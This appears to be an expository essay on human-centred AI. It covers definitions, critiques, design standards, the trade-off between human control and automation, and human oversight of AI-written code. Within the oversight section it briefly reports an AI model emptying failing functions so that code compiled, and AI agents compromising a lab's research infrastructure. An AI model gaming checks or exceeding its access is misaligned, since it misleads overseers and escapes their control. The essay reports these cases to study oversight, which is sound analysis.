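# Human-centred AI: what it means to design for users, stakeholders and society, and how human-compatible AI fits in

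## What "human-centred" means, and which humans are meant

Human-centred AI is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which people design, use and judge systems according to what those systems do for people. "Human-centric AI", the form common in European policy, means the same thing. Universities, companies and governments all use the phrase, often together with "trustworthy AI", which is AI that deserves trust because it is lawful, ethical and robust. They agree on rather little beyond the phrase. "Human-centred" can describe a designer's aim to give doctors a clearer screen, a city's aim to have fewer cars on its roads, or a legislator's aim to protect job applicants, although these aims concern different people and may conflict.

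### Where the term comes from

The idea of human-centred AI is older than the name. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a "symbiosis" of people and computers, in which people would set the goals and judge the results while machines did the routine work. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for augmenting human intellect with computers that would help people think through hard problems. Both had in mind a skilled professional working at a machine.

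Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes the wider history as a shift from fitting people to machines to fitting machines to people. Before the Second World War, engineers built the machine and trained the operator to fit it. After the war, they began to design controls and displays to fit the operator. Computing went through the same change in the 1980s. Personal computers were spreading, but designers still built mainly for experts, and Donald Norman and others responded with human-centred design. The international standard for human-centred design, ISO 9241-210, describes its aim as making systems "usable and useful by focusing on the users, their needs and requirements".

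That sentence mentions only users. The computer scientist Batya Friedman broadened this focus in the 1990s with value-sensitive design. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2023) recounts that this approach also considered the values of people whom a technology affects indirectly. When researchers began applying "human-centred" to AI, around 2018 to 2020, they inherited both the focus on users and the broader concern for everyone affected.

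An elevator or a word processor follows fixed rules, so a designer who gets the controls right has done most of the job. Xu points out that AI systems learn, give uncertain outputs and sometimes act without a command, so human-centred design has to cover their behaviour as well as their controls. Interest in human-centred AI grew fast. The philosopher Mark Ryan, a critic of the movement, counted at least 27 universities with a laboratory or institute devoted to it, and found 1,657 works on it in the Scopus research database, most of them published since 2019.

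### Three definitions

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in its 2019 ethics guidelines that human-centric AI rests on a commitment to use AI "in the service of humanity and the common good". The European Union has since attached requirements and legal duties to the idea. Also in 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles under which human-centred values mean respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and probably the best-known advocate of human-centred AI, starts from the individual user. In a passage of his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that Wang and colleagues quote, he asks for products that "amplify, augment, empower, and enhance human performance".

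A hiring example shows how much these wordings differ. Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applications. The recruiter is its user, a person who operates an AI system or receives its output directly. The applicant is an affected person, someone whose life the system changes though they do not use it. Shneiderman's wording focuses on the recruiter and whether the program helps them find good candidates. The OECD's wording focuses on the applicant, who has a right to equal treatment. The Expert Group's wording extends the concern to what happens to a labour market in which most employers rely on the same few programs. A program could help the recruiter a great deal and still do badly on the other two counts.

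Shneiderman's programme is broader than the phrase about human performance suggests. Xu describes Shneiderman's proposals for governance, which cover software teams, company management, outside certification and government regulation, and his two-dimensional framework, in which human control and automation can both be high. But the phrase about human performance is the one that other authors repeat, and it concerns what a person can do with a tool.

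### Users, communities and society

In 2022, the computer scientist James Landay, vice director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), proposed that designers should work at the levels of user, community and society. His scheme tries to cover both the people who use a system and the wider group it affects. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) gives his account.

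Landay's example is the self-driving car. For the user, designers find out what the person in the car needs and can do, and use that to decide what goes on the console. For the community, they make sure from the start that the car works with cyclists, pedestrians and others who are not driving. For society, they ask transport experts how such cars would affect the whole system of roads and towns. Landay cited a Texas study in which researchers predicted more congestion because more people would move farther from work and commute. He asked whether, if that prediction is right, the money should go to public transport instead.

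Testing with passengers could not have raised that question. Passengers can help improve the console, and cyclists can help make the car safer to ride beside, but both exercises assume the car will be built. Designers can conclude that they should build something else only if they look at society as a whole. The evidence is also weakest at that level. A designer can watch a passenger misread a console, but predicting the congestion requires forecasting where people will choose to live.

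Landay described different methods for each level in a later talk, which Stanford HAI's *“AI For Good” Isn't Good Enough* (2024) summarises. At the user level, designers test repeatedly with users. At the community level, they involve the people concerned early on. At the level of society, they forecast a project's effects and try to reduce the bad ones for as long as the project runs.

Cyclists and pedestrians are affected persons, and so they are also stakeholders, a term that covers any person or group with an interest in a system, including users, workers, owners and regulators. Community-centred design is therefore a form of stakeholder-centred design that involves the groups who live with the technology. Designing for society also takes in effects that no group would raise as its own concern, such as a slow change in how far people live from their work. Xu instead divides the scale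 into individual, organisational, ecosystem and macrosocial levels. This separates out the hospital or firm that deploys a system, which Landay's scheme includes among the stakeholders.

### Four questions

Whether designers focus on users, stakeholders or society, they still have to decide whose interests count, how to learn what those interests are, how to resolve conflicts between them, and what to measure to tell whether the system has succeeded.

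Jodi Forlizzi, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, described a case at Stanford HAI's conference that shows why the choice of people matters. Her team worked with the hospitality union Unite Here to study automation in hotels and casinos. One casino had replaced its bartenders with automated systems. The cocktail servers, who now had to get their drinks from a machine, complained that it was slow and made poor drinks, that they had to send in smaller orders to avoid contamination, and that they earned fewer tips. The servers were the system's users, the bartenders were affected persons who had lost their work to it, and the casino was the customer, so any judgment of the system depends on which group is asked.

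Methods of learning what people need differ in whom they reach. Usability testing requires someone who operates the system, so it would have reached the servers but missed the bartenders. Interviews and workshops can reach both. Many AI companies rely on ratings instead. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and used some of this feedback to train later models. Ratings are cheap and plentiful, but they record preferences (what a person chooses or says they want), which can differ from interests (what is good for that person).

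Conflicts between stakeholders are harder to handle, and advocates of human-centred AI tend to say less about them. Forlizzi recommended teams of workers, managers and software designers with opposed views, and Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University told the same conference to aim for "productive discomfort". This brings conflicts into the open, but there must still be a rule for deciding them. The rule could be a vote, a veto for those with most to lose, a right that no majority may override or, as is usual in a company, that whoever pays decides. Forlizzi's comparison of Amazon and UPS, which both monitor their delivery drivers, gives a small example. By her account, algorithms do more of the managing at Amazon, which has led to questionable dismissals, while at UPS people review the data and drivers can take grievances to them.

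Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research complained that developers mostly optimise for accuracy and ask what a model can do, when they should ask what people can do with it. She gave the example of a Palestinian man who posted "Good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and police arrested and questioned him before the company apologised. In an accuracy score, this is one error among a great many and counts no more than a harmless mistranslation.

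Human-compatible AI, proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, builds its answers to the four questions into the machine itself. The machine's objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it remains uncertain what these are, so it has to keep learning them from people. User-centred, stakeholder-centred and society-centred AI instead answer the questions through the design process, in which people run tests, hold meetings and make forecasts.

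### How loosely researchers use the term

To learn what researchers mean by human-centred AI, Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped peer-reviewed work that explicitly used "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" or a variant. Xu puts the total at more than 250 studies. Wang and colleagues list the map's four clusters: explainable and interpretable AI, approaches to designing and evaluating AI, human teaming with AI, and ethical AI. The term can therefore cover both a method for showing why a neural network labelled an image as a tumour and an essay on fairness in policing. Capel and Brereton found "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to frame, design and evaluate such AI, and they added their own definition.

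Because their method searches for a label, it includes people who use the label for decoration and misses people who design carefully for users but call the work something else. The map is therefore good evidence of how people use the term, but weaker evidence of how much human-centred work people do.

New definitions have not made the term less ambiguous. *Defining Human-Centered AI* (2023) reviews the existing definitions and proposes a new one that combines their main features. The definition in Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?* includes needs, values, well-being, empathy, ethics, user experience and societal goals, without ranking them. Wang and colleagues suspect that how researchers understand the term depends largely on their training, interests and professional circle. They also report that the term is used more narrowly in practice, with developers of large language models,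 the systems behind chatbots, mostly evaluating short-term effects on individual users. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a separate name, "social-centered AI", for work on groups and institutions, which Landay counts as part of human-centred AI.

*What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (Pyae, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to find a common core. Pyae collected 81 definitions, drew 78 attributes of human-centredness from them, consulted 15 experts, and surveyed 120 respondents to learn how AI practitioners rate the attributes. The resulting framework has 26 attributes in four tiers, with ethical foundations such as fairness and transparency at the top and usability next. "Human values" received the highest average rating, 5.91, while "stakeholder engagement" averaged 5.07 and was placed in the lowest tier.

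That gap is modest, and both ratings are favourable. It is also easy to rate "human values" highly in a survey that doesn't require giving anything up for them. The counting is unclear too, because Pyae reports discarding the attributes that occurred rarely, yet the 15 frequent and 63 moderately frequent ones already add up to 78. Still, practitioners rated human values highest and asking people about their interests near the bottom, which leaves open how anyone is supposed to learn what those values are.

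By contrast, *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that an engineer could check. A human-centred agent interacts with people collaboratively, pursues goals that neither harm them nor conflict with their own, and is never fully autonomous. It must be able to observe signals that a person wants to interrupt it, and its actions must be directly relevant to the people around it. A program that grants mortgages therefore falls under the definition, while a program that steers a satellite does not, even if television viewers would notice a mistake. The definition is clear but focuses on people in direct contact with the machine, and the paper concedes that actions can also be relevant to people through long causal chains.

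### Ryan's objection

Ryan published his critique in 2024, after reading 20 texts on human-centred AI in the light of Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things*. Foucault, a French philosopher, argued in that book that "man", as an object of knowledge, is a recent invention that may pass away. Ryan makes two main complaints.

One objection is that AI already centres on humans, because people build it for human purposes. Ryan found nobody who describes their own work as machine-centred, and he thinks advocates who promise to move humans to the centre are attacking a straw man. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, likewise holds that AI necessarily involves human thought.

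The other objection is that the advocates never say what "human" means. Calling some values more human than others requires a settled account of human nature, but such accounts change from age to age. People who claimed to speak for the truly human have often used that claim to exclude others. The problem is worse when the same advocates hope to merge human and machine intelligence, because what counts as human would then change along with the technology it is meant to judge. A later study, *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025), draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to make a related criticism, that the literature tends to picture a universal, individual human being and to neglect political life. Ryan also argues that such an empty word lets companies claim virtue without having to act on it, which he calls "human-washing".

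Shneiderman, however, called the approach "still a minority position" in HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*. He and Ryan may both be right. Nobody professes to put machines first, but a team whose success depends on an accuracy score will work on that score, and Amershi's example shows how far this can take it from what people need. Calling the work human-centred doesn't guarantee that it will meet those needs either. In *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023) doubted that the existing principles and practices do enough to shift developers' attention from technology to people.

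The best reply to Ryan is to drop the contrast between humans and machines and ask which humans AI should serve. The casino's bartending machine is made for people, but that doesn't help the servers. A developer's claim to be human-centred can be tested once the developer has said whose interests count, how the team learns about them, how it settles conflicts and what it measures. A car company that claims to serve everyone on the road but tests only with passengers fails by its own standard, and seeing this requires no theory of human nature. Ryan also asks how more human involvement can remove bias if prejudice enters AI through human data and human designers. That depends on who becomes involved. People hurt by the errors may notice what the people who chose the data overlooked.

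Answering the four questions doesn't fully meet Ryan's objection. A video service could count its viewers' interests, learn them from clicks, choose the more popular option and measure hours watched. It would have answered all four questions, but its viewers might still be worse off. A critic who says so has to claim that something is good for people whether or not they choose it, and that claim relies on some view of what a good human life contains, much as Ryan said. His last complaint also stands. He asks whether a more human-centred approach to anything is wise, given what human self-regard has done to the climate and to other species. The list of those whose interests count could include animals, but an approach that took their interests seriously could no longer be called human-centred.

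## Designing for the user: needs, control and automation

Designers have more experience serving users than serving anyone else a system affects, and have documented much of it. The standard account is part 210 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed as current in 2025. A team that follows it should learn what users need, but must still decide how much to automate and how much control to leave with the user. Shneiderman's framework addresses that decision. Both the standard and the framework are older than today's AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves and make it much harder for a user to stay in control.

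### The design cycle of ISO 9241-210

ISO divides human-centred design into four activities: studying the context of use, specifying what users require, producing a design and evaluating it. The team then repeats these activities.

The context of use covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their technical, physical, social and organisational surroundings. The team would watch recruiters at work, then write profiles of them, descriptions of how they do the job now, and "personas", which are invented but typical users. It might learn that a recruiter has one afternoon to review 300 applications and must later defend her shortlist to a manager.

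The team derives requirements from this. If the recruiter has to defend her choices, she must be able to see within seconds why the program put one applicant above another. The designers then sketch a screen on paper and later build a working prototype that meets the requirements.

Evaluation means giving the prototype to recruiters and observing what they do. Suppose it gives each application a score out of 100, and nobody opens one that scores below 70. The designers meant the score as a hint, but recruiters are using it to rule out applications without reading them. So the team goes back, perhaps as far as the requirements, and tries a version that replaces the score with the evidence behind it. ISO expects teams to go back like this, because designers can't specify every detail of the interaction at the start and users express their needs better once they have something to react to.

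The team has a further reason to keep repeating the design cycle when the product uses AI. The ranking will change when developers retrain the model, and applicants will learn to tailor their applications to it, so the results of a test before release soon go out of date. ISO lists long-term monitoring among the results of evaluation, although a team designing a word processor could skip it with little harm.

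ISO measures success by usability, which has three parts: how accurately and completely users achieve their goals, what resources they use, and how well the experience meets their needs and expectations. All three concern the recruiter. Yet ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" because the standard also covers "impacts on a number of stakeholders, not just those typically considered as users". ISO adds that people often use the two terms as synonyms.

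The methods only partly match the choice of word. ISO tells teams to identify every relevant group, including people whom a product affects indirectly, so a team that never thought about job applicants would be breaking the standard. But the principle on participation in design concerns users, and the evaluation is "user-centred", which ISO explains as being from the user's perspective. The clause on requirements has a heading for the needs of users and other stakeholders, but the next two headings cover deriving user requirements and resolving trade-offs between them. If a recruiter wants speed and an applicant wants a careful reading, the conflict is between a user and another stakeholder, and whoever commissions the program will probably settle it.

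A team could add applicants to its tests without changing the cycle. In practice, teams seem to do less than ISO asks. In *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023) reviewed 125 works on human-centred AI. They concluded that current practice concentrates on individual pairings of a person and an AI system, and that human-centred specialists often join a project too late or not at all.

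### Shneiderman's two axes

The hiring program could reject applicants by itself, or it could only highlight words for the recruiter. Engineers have long placed such options on a single scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels, from full human control to full computer autonomy. The Society of Automotive Engineers later defined six levels for cars, from no automation to a car that drives as well as a person in every situation. On a scale like this, each step towards automation takes some control away from the human.

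Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that trade-off, while admitting that he had printed the same line in his own textbook. He makes human control one axis and computer automation another, so that a design can be high or low on each:

- **Low control, low automation:** a mousetrap or a clock. Land mines belong here too.
- **High control, low automation:** playing the piano, riding a bicycle, baking. People do these things partly for the pleasure of mastering them, and a machine that took over would spoil the point.
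- **Low control, high automation:** an airbag or a pacemaker, which must act before a person could decide anything. Designers have to test such devices very thoroughly, because nobody can step in.
- **High control, high automation:** a surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach.

Shneiderman wants designers to aim for the last of these often, though not always, particularly for complex tasks that people do not yet understand well. His most familiar example is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand while the screen shows the picture the user would get. If the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person's face to refocus.

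He also describes four designs for a device that gives morphine to a patient after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount. An automated pump chooses the dose from the time of day and body sensors, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient ask for more, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. The design he prefers keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to choose a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient, and connects hundreds of pumps to a hospital control centre where staff watch for problems.

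This last design shows a weakness in the framework. The patient decides when to ask for relief, but the software now has more control over the dose, and the control-centre staff have powers that no patient has. Whether this counts as high human control depends on which decision and which person we consider. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do. Until those measures exist, a designer's claim to have combined high human control with high automation will be hard to disprove.

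The framework also has two danger zones at its edges. Shneiderman puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the zone of excessive automation. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The plane's MCAS software, which relied on a single sensor, could push the nose down by itself. He says the designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override.

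Excessive human control is also dangerous, because people make deadly mistakes. The remedy is often an interlock, a device that blocks an action under certain conditions. A pilot cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and some cars will not start if the driver fails a breath test. These interlocks take control away from the user, and few people would want it back. Mistakes by pilots and drivers also put other people at risk, so even a theory that starts from users can't aim only to give them more control.

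### Eighteen guidelines for the screen

Shneiderman's axes set out what a designer should aim for, but not what to put on the screen. Amershi and her colleagues at Microsoft addressed this in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), which proposes 18 rules for products that use AI. A Microsoft page of the same title groups the rules by when they apply.

| Moment | What the designer should do |
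|---|---|
| First use | Make clear what the system can do, and how well it can do it |
| During use | Time its help to suit the user's task; show information relevant to that task; respect social norms; avoid reinforcing stereotypes |
| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to call up, to dismiss and to correct; have it do less when it is unsure what the user wants; explain why it did what it did |
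| Over time | Have it remember recent interactions and learn from the user's behaviour; change it cautiously; invite feedback; show how the user's actions will affect it; offer overall settings; announce changes |

The third row is the most distinctive. Amershi and colleagues assume that an AI system will sometimes be wrong, however well its makers build it, and ask what the user can do when that happens, whereas designers of ordinary software mostly try to prevent errors. For the hiring program, these rules would let a recruiter move an applicant up the list in one step and see why the program had ranked them so low.

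Jude (2020), in a summary also titled *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, describes how the list was made. The team collected 168 candidate rules from AI products, public articles and research papers, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut these to 20 guidelines. It then tried them out in a modified heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators check a product for places where it follows or breaks a rule. In a later round, 49 design practitioners tested the guidelines against 20 popular AI products, and the team settled on 18 guidelines.

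These rules have been tested more than most lists of AI principles, but the test was of their relevance. Practitioners can tell whether a rule applies to a music service and whether the service follows it, which doesn't establish that listeners are better off when it does. The judges were also designers standing in for users. The rules about correction assume that the user is there to notice the mistake. A recruiter looking at a ranked list may well notice it, but someone who hands an agent a task in the morning and returns in the afternoon sees only the final result.

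### Formal and effective control

A person has formal control of a system if they have the authority and the means, such as a stop button, to stop or overrule it. Effective control also requires the time, information and skill to use those means when it matters. If Shneiderman's account of the 737 MAX is right, the pilots had a way to override the software but lacked the information and training to use it well. The difference between formal and effective control also matters to legislators, who increasingly require human oversight.

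Software development offers the best evidence on what happens to effective control when AI agents do most of the work, because programmers keep detailed records. A programmer submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague customarily reads before the change becomes part of the product. This review gives the colleague a chance to understand what the change does and to refuse it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written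 work. Not all of that rise is due to AI. The study's main estimate, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with other developers in the same month, was a gain of 46%.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on roughly three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of attention to give, and the additional pull requests went through without it.

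An approval without comment is ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues also found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So perhaps much of the lost review had been a formality. But these measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands any more, and faults that have yet to show up. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on AI spending. The figures are good evidence that effective control can shrink while formal control stays in place, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does.

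How often people review AI-assisted code depends on who is doing the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The human review rate for pull requests made without AI stayed at about 80%, and the rate for those made with AI was typically 8 points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI received no outside review or comment.

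### One engineer and a million lines

The strongest case for combining high human control with high automation, as Shneiderman favours, comes from a single project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and added about a million lines of code. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

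Sumner ran about 50 workflows in all, at most four at once, with about 64 copies of Claude at work. In each workflow, one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change and none of the writer's reasoning, so that reasoning could not influence them.

A million lines in 11 days is more than 60 a minute, day and night, so nobody could have read all of the code as it appeared. Sumner concentrated on the process that produced it. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. When the agents began to overwrite one another's work, he stopped them and changed their instructions. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude emptied the functions that caused errors, so the code compiled but the program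 was useless. He gave the reviewing agents a rule against such workarounds, and the problem was gone within hours. He also read much of the old and new code side by side and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

By his count, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), and his team has fixed them all. One came from a line of code that looks almost the same in both languages but that Rust leaves out of the finished program. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. He has a stake in this account because the model is his employer's, but he is open about that and publishes the mistakes.

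This seems to be a fair example of high automation with high human control. Several conditions made it possible. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that was not part of the translation, and the old program's behaviour defined what the new one should do. Sumner had written the first version himself and could recognise a suspicious result. Merging the code did not release it, so there was time to find faults before most users met them. A team building something new would have no old program to compare with, and often no engineer who knows the code so well.

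OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes more ordinary use, though a frontier AI laboratory may not be typical. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an unclear outcome.

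That figure could be a sign that control is working, since researchers evidently follow what their agents do and correct them. It also means that the agents were not yet reliable enough to leave alone. The figure can't show how often someone should have intervened and did not, because it covers only tasks that ended well. OpenAI describes a case in which intervention came too late to prevent harm. On 20 July 2026, it shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company had been able to shut the service down all along, but that ability was of no use until somebody knew there was a reason to use it.

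### What Shneiderman could reply

Shneiderman wrote his paper in February 2020, before anyone could give an AI agent a day's work, but it already contains much of a reply to the software company's trouble. He would probably class that trouble as excessive automation, a design fault that better design can fix. He asks for independent oversight and for audit trails that let people review failures and near misses. He also asks for interfaces that make a machine's behaviour predictable, with small and reversible actions, a constant display of what is going on, and reports of progress and completion.

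Audit trails help when people can undo the damage. Shneiderman mentions sudden stock market crashes caused by trading algorithms, where managers with good logs can often repair the losses. Logs help less when nobody can reverse the harm, and somebody still has to read them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people did too little of that reading.

Independent oversight is more promising, because a review board or an outside auditor can have time that the user lacks. Shneiderman also includes certifiers, insurers and government agencies. They can keep a system under firm human control even when its user cannot follow what it does. But the user then has to trust the people who hold that control, such as the hospital staff who watch over the morphine pumps. This arrangement is reasonable for elevators, but it falls short of the promise to empower the user.

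Following the advice about interfaces can use up much of the time that an agent is meant to save. If an agent showed its plan before starting and asked for approval every few minutes, the user would have much the same control as with a phone camera, but would have to sit and watch. Shneiderman concedes that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have little to do, and that they may lose the skills they need when automation fails. He leaves both as difficult questions.

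High control and high automation seem to go together when checking a result takes much less work than producing it. A glance is enough to check a photograph, and Bun's tests could check a million lines of code. The hiring program is harder to check, because the recruiter would have to read the applications to find out whether it has ranked the applicants well, and that is the work she bought it to avoid. She could read a random sample from the bottom of the list each week, but her employer would have to give her the time.

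## Enhancing human capabilities, and how to measure it

Almost everyone who writes about human-centred AI wants it to enhance what people can do. But "enhance" can mean three things, and a tool may achieve one while undermining another.

Suppose a recruiter judges applications more accurately with a program than without it. The program has improved her assisted performance, meaning her results while using it. If she also judges better without the program than she used to, her unaided ability has grown. And if the program gives her more real choice about how to work and live, it has widened her freedom. Researchers have measured assisted performance many times, unaided ability much less often, and freedom hardly at all.

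### Capability as freedom

The idea of measuring freedom comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who introduced what became the capability approach in a 1979 lecture. Sen argued that income is a poor measure of how well people live, because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A bicycle, for example, gives mobility only to someone who can ride it. Satisfaction is a poor measure too, since people who have gone without for long enough learn to expect little. He proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, which distinguishes someone who is fasting from someone who is starving, because only the person fasting could eat.

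The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's political and material surroundings. Sen declined to set a list and left the choice to public debate. Both approaches partly answer Ryan's complaint that human-centred AI has no account of what is good for people, because Nussbaum gives an explicit account and Sen proposes a way for people to work one out.

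If the hiring program saves the recruiter two hours a day, she might use them to interview more applicants or to go home early. Her employer might instead double her caseload and forbid her to work without the program. Her assisted performance would be the same in both cases, but she would have more options only in the first. A designer therefore can't tell from the software alone whether it gives people more freedom, because that depends on the terms on which they use it. After its 2022 conference, Stanford HAI similarly asked whether a sharp focus on productivity neglects autonomy, freedom and happiness.

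Freedom is also hard to measure because usage data doesn't record the options people had but didn't take. An evaluator would have to ask whether the recruiter could refuse to use the program without penalty, or could still do her job if she moved to a firm that didn't have it. Some AI researchers have tried to turn a related idea, empowerment, into a mathematical objective for machines.

### Guest's three classes

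Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, sorts technologies by their effect on mental work. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, which the journal *Behavioral Sciences* published in April 2026, she counts as AI any relationship in which a machine appears to take over some human cognitive labour. By that definition even an abacus can be AI. She then distinguishes three classes:

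- **Enhancement** is beneficial and builds skill. People who practise with an abacus get better at mental arithmetic, and an abacus is useless without someone who can work it.
- **Replacement** is neutral. Alarm clocks took over from "knocker-uppers", people paid to wake workers in the morning, and the sleepers lost no ability.
- **Displacement** is harmful. It removes skill and hides the people whose labour keeps the machine going. Guest's examples include the garment factory that took over from the tailor, and the electronic computer that took over from the women who calculated trajectories for NASA.

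A tool's class can depend on who uses it. A calculator does an adult little harm, but a child who uses one before learning to add may never learn properly. Guest is concerned mainly with what people can do unaided and with workers whom a technology pushes aside or hides, so a tool can still count as displacement even if it produces excellent results.

The boundaries between Guest's classes are unclear. Her tables list the adult's calculator as replacement, while her text calls it "likely enhancement". She also classes all image generators, companion chatbots and language models that write essays as displacement. Her treatment of the calculator suggests that this classification is too hasty, because a language model can write a pupil's essay or question the pupil about a draft, and these uses may affect the pupil's skill differently.

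### When a team beats both its members

A person and an AI system show complementarity if they score higher together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) frames this in terms of errors and treats complementarity as something a team either has or lacks on a given task and set of data. A recruiter and an AI system may therefore show complementarity when hiring for nursing jobs but not for sales jobs.

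Suppose the recruiter has to decide whether each of 100 applicants meets the advertised requirements, and each case has a correct answer. She gets 80 right alone, the program gets 85 right alone, and together they get 83. The program has helped her, but this is not complementarity, because the program would have made two fewer mistakes without her. A year later she takes an equally hard test without the program and scores 76. Using the program raised her score by three points, but her unaided ability has since fallen by four.

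The team's score of 83 is disappointing because she and the program could do much better together. If her mistakes are unrelated to the program's, both are right about 68 applicants, only she is right about 12, only the program is right about 17, and both are wrong about 3. Someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would score 97. They disagree about 29 applicants, and she has to pick the right answer for at least 18 of them to beat the program. A team score of 83 means she did so for 15, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

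There is less to gain if their mistakes overlap. If the program is right about every applicant she judges correctly, the best possible score is 85, and her input can only lower it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns of this problem in research, where people and AI systems may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, the human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people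 alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the team beat them by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks that other researchers ran with the same interface and participant pool illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI again 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, but the experiments they combined were not designed to test this.

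The kind of task mattered too. Teams showed a loss when choosing between fixed options and a gain of 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. That gain was based on 34 results and could have been due to chance.

These experiments mostly used older systems that classify or predict, so their results might not apply to today's models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again outperformed people alone (by 0.53) but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone (by 0.35). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap.

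AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures are probably wrong. Its agreement with the earlier analysis is still reassuring, because the two sets of studies hardly overlap. The most troubling finding may be that only 171 results, fewer than one in ten, allowed a comparison with AI alone. The rest don't show whether adding a person made the AI's performance better or worse.

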